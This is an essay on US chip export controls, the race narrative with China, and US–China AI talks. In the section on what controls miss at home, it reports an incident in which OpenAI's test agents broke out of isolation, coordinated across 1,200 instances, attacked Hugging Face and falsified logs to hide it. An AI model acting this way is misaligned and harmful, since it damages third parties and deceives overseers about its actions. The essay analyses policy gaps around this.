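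Suppose an advocate persuades a senator that every month of the American lead matters, then returns a year later to support a testing rule that would delay new models by two months. The advocate can answer that chip controls lengthen the lead and that testing is a good use of the extra time, but a lobbyist against the rule can make a simpler case by repeating the advocate's original argument.

Nobody has measured this effect. The best evidence would be lawmakers citing safety advocates' warnings about China as their reason for opposing a safety rule. In Transformer's account of the campaigns against SB 1047 and the state laws, the China argument comes from companies, investors and lobbying groups. The industry's use of the race with China is therefore well documented, while the advocates' contribution is plausible but unproven, and probably small.

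### The race as a self-fulfilling story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is a leading critic of the race narrative. With Transformer's editor and two other co-authors, he traced how technology companies used that narrative to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. In a separate paper, he calls the idea of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI is real but mostly among American companies.

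Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that if American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could then lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei's hostility to China creates the arms race he says he wants to avoid.

Export controls could add to the problem. In *The real stakes of the AI race*, Rhodium Group expects tougher measures to drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

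There is some direct evidence of harm to cooperation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project accused American lawmakers of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

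But the participant in Shanghai was complaining about the Trump administration's plan, and Sanders's critic represented the industry. Chinese reactions to safety advocates themselves are rarer. Stan reported in September 2026 that Beijing had called Amodei's plan for slowing AI a Cold War script. The plan relied on keeping chips from China, so Beijing would probably have disliked it whatever its tone.

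### Whether Beijing is racing to general AI

China's published plans give little support to the idea that its government is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy, concentrates on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

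The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised around $2 billion through private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks a truly general AI would need to be able to act in the physical world.

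This evidence has limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are closed, so outsiders have to infer its aims from public statements and successive versions of its rules. A government could also race without announcing it, or start once American companies had shown what was possible.

Supporters of the controls can even cite some of the evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the controls may be one reason China isn't racing.

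The claim that Beijing is already in an all-out race to AGI is therefore poorly supported. But someone who thinks a Chinese company might build dangerous AI by following American companies has a reason to restrict chips whether or not Beijing has a plan for AGI.

### Talks while the controls continued

The controls did not make cooperation impossible, since the United States and China agreed to AI talks in 2026. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a regular dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

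According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry similarly said the two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

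Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after BIS released the remote access rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

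The results so far are modest. The understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out a binding treaty for now.

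Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. On that view, a longer American lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but also more anxious to close the gap.

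The talks show that chip controls and some cooperation on AI can coexist, but not how far the two governments would have gone without the controls or the talk of a race. The harm to cooperation is real in individual cases, but nobody has shown that it is large, and safety advocates probably caused less of it than the administration or the industry did.

### Whether controls give bargaining power

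Advocates reply that controls may help cooperation by giving the United States something to offer. Both countries did bargain over chips. Zhang (2026) expected chips to be part of the most consequential negotiations at the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, interprets China's summoning of Nvidia over alleged backdoors as a way to pressure Washington while reducing China's dependence on American chips.

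This is evidence that both governments treated chips as leverage, but not that the leverage made AI safer. Neither government's account of the September agreement mentions any change to the chip controls in return for a safety commitment. The talks came with tariff cuts and an extension of a trade truce, so Beijing may have agreed to them for reasons unrelated to chips.

Aschenbrenner's version is more ambitious. He wanted the United States to win a clear lead and then use it to establish an international safety system. Rendall and colleagues find three weak assumptions in this plan:

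- China would not start a war to stop the United States from building superintelligence first.
- The United States could then pressure China into accepting its safety system, or disarm it, at an acceptable cost.
- The American government would use its advantage to make AI safe.

The last assumption is the most serious problem for safety advocates. Export controls can give a president bargaining power, but they cannot make him ask for safety. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

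Rendall and colleagues propose a kind of cooperation that needs less trust. No government benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country could similarly share safety research while continuing to restrict chips.

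### "Doomers" and the question of motive

In autumn 2025, shortly before the Senate voted on the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia campaigned against it as a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia had up to $50 billion in potential AI chip sales to China at stake over the following year.

The attack puzzled the bill's Republican supporters, since Senator Banks had presented the bill as an "America First amendment". The Senate passed it anyway. Negotiators later dropped it, but there is no evidence that the word "doomer" influenced them more than the administration's opposition did. The label also did not deter Republicans for long from supporting chip controls, as the wide margins in committee for the 2026 chip bills showed.

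Nvidia's charge had some basis. Donors and researchers worried about catastrophic AI risk helped shape chip policy, and groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund talked to Congress about China's military without mentioning loss of control over AI. Opponents can present the gap between an advocate's public argument and main concern as a hidden agenda. If advocates had talked openly about loss of control, opponents would have had less to expose, but it would also have been easier to label the advocates "doomers".

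In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit one's own business. He blamed the company mainly for the spread of state AI laws, so its support for domestic safety rules provoked the attack more than its position on China did. He attacked Anthropic even though it agreed with the administration that America had to stay ahead.

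Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. But a company that used safety only as a cover would probably support rules for others and resist rules for itself. Anthropic has backed state laws that bind it, and Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. A skeptic could answer that a rich company can afford to comply with regulation more easily than a small competitor can. That is a good reason to examine the details of any rule Anthropic supports, but the same is true of almost any company that asks for regulation.

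The attacks are well documented, but the damage they did is not. Suspicion of the donors behind AI safety work was already appearing in the press in 2023, and Nvidia would have fought limits on its sales no matter who proposed them.

### What the controls miss at home

Chip controls restrict American companies when they export chips or supply them to certain foreign customers, but don't regulate how those companies build AI. An incident in July 2026 is a useful test of how much that limit matters.

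While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to VOA, which cites Reuters, they also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

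The agents took harmful action nobody had asked for and hid it, which is close to what safety advocates fear most. This happened at a leading American company, and none of the main chip measures would have prevented it.

| Measure | What it checks | Effect on the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses | Who receives a chip abroad and for what use | None, because OpenAI is not a restricted user |
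| Remote access rule | Whether Chinese and other restricted companies rent the chips | None, because the agents were OpenAI's own |
| Location verification | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | None, because no chip was in the wrong place |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of advanced chips to China | None |
| Workload verification, as first proposed for study | What kind of computation a chip performs | Possibly some, but only for exported chips and after years of research |

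Other kinds of rules could have helped, including standards for isolating agents during tests, access to the company's systems for outside evaluators, and a duty to stop a test when agents begin to leave it.

Advocates can reply that nobody designed export controls to supervise OpenAI, and that a careless Chinese developer could cause a similar incident. The controls limit how many agents such a developer can run in total, but they would not necessarily stop a group of 1,200 agents. If one server with eight H100 chips can run 32 agents at once, the group needs 38 servers, or about 300 chips. If a server can run only 16, the group needs 600 chips. Both numbers are below the 758 H100s at which the remote access rule's worldwide license requirement begins.

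The incident is therefore a fair test of the advocates' priorities, though not of export controls as a policy. People whose main concern is losing control of AI spent much of their effort on a measure that does not apply to the companies most likely to lose control first. This gap in coverage is the best established of the four alleged costs, because it follows from the rules themselves.

### Whether chips displaced other work

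It is harder to show that safety advocates would have won rules for American developers if they had put less effort into chip controls. They turned to chips partly because other federal routes seemed closed. Many of them, including Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation, worked on both chip controls and rules for developers.

The public record described here contains no evidence from budgets or staff time that work on chip controls displaced other advocacy, and no case of a group dropping its support for a domestic safety rule to keep its Republican allies on chips. Advocates must have worked on chips for some time that they could have used elsewhere, but it is unknown whether this changed any outcome.

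The chip coalition seems to be of limited use for domestic rules, because wanting to beat China has not automatically led its members to support supervising American companies. Senator Warren keeps the two subjects apart, which allows colleagues who oppose AI regulation to join her on chips. Obernolte, who rejected licensing for frontier AI in 2024, had still not agreed to a stronger FRONTIER Act in late 2026.

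Some people who made the race argument have since become more worried about AI itself. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's AI chief, he warned in an essay that humanity might not be able to keep control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to "rein in frontier AI labs" and pause advanced AI development. The focus on China did not stop lawmakers from calling for limits on American developers, though it may have delayed them.

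Cooperation with China also depends on rules for American companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that one likely use of the new incident channel would be to report an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Before the channel can work, he said, both governments need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Some American states require such reports, but Congress has not passed a federal requirement. Without one, OpenAI could have another incident like the one at Hugging Face, and the US government might not learn of it in time to warn Beijing.
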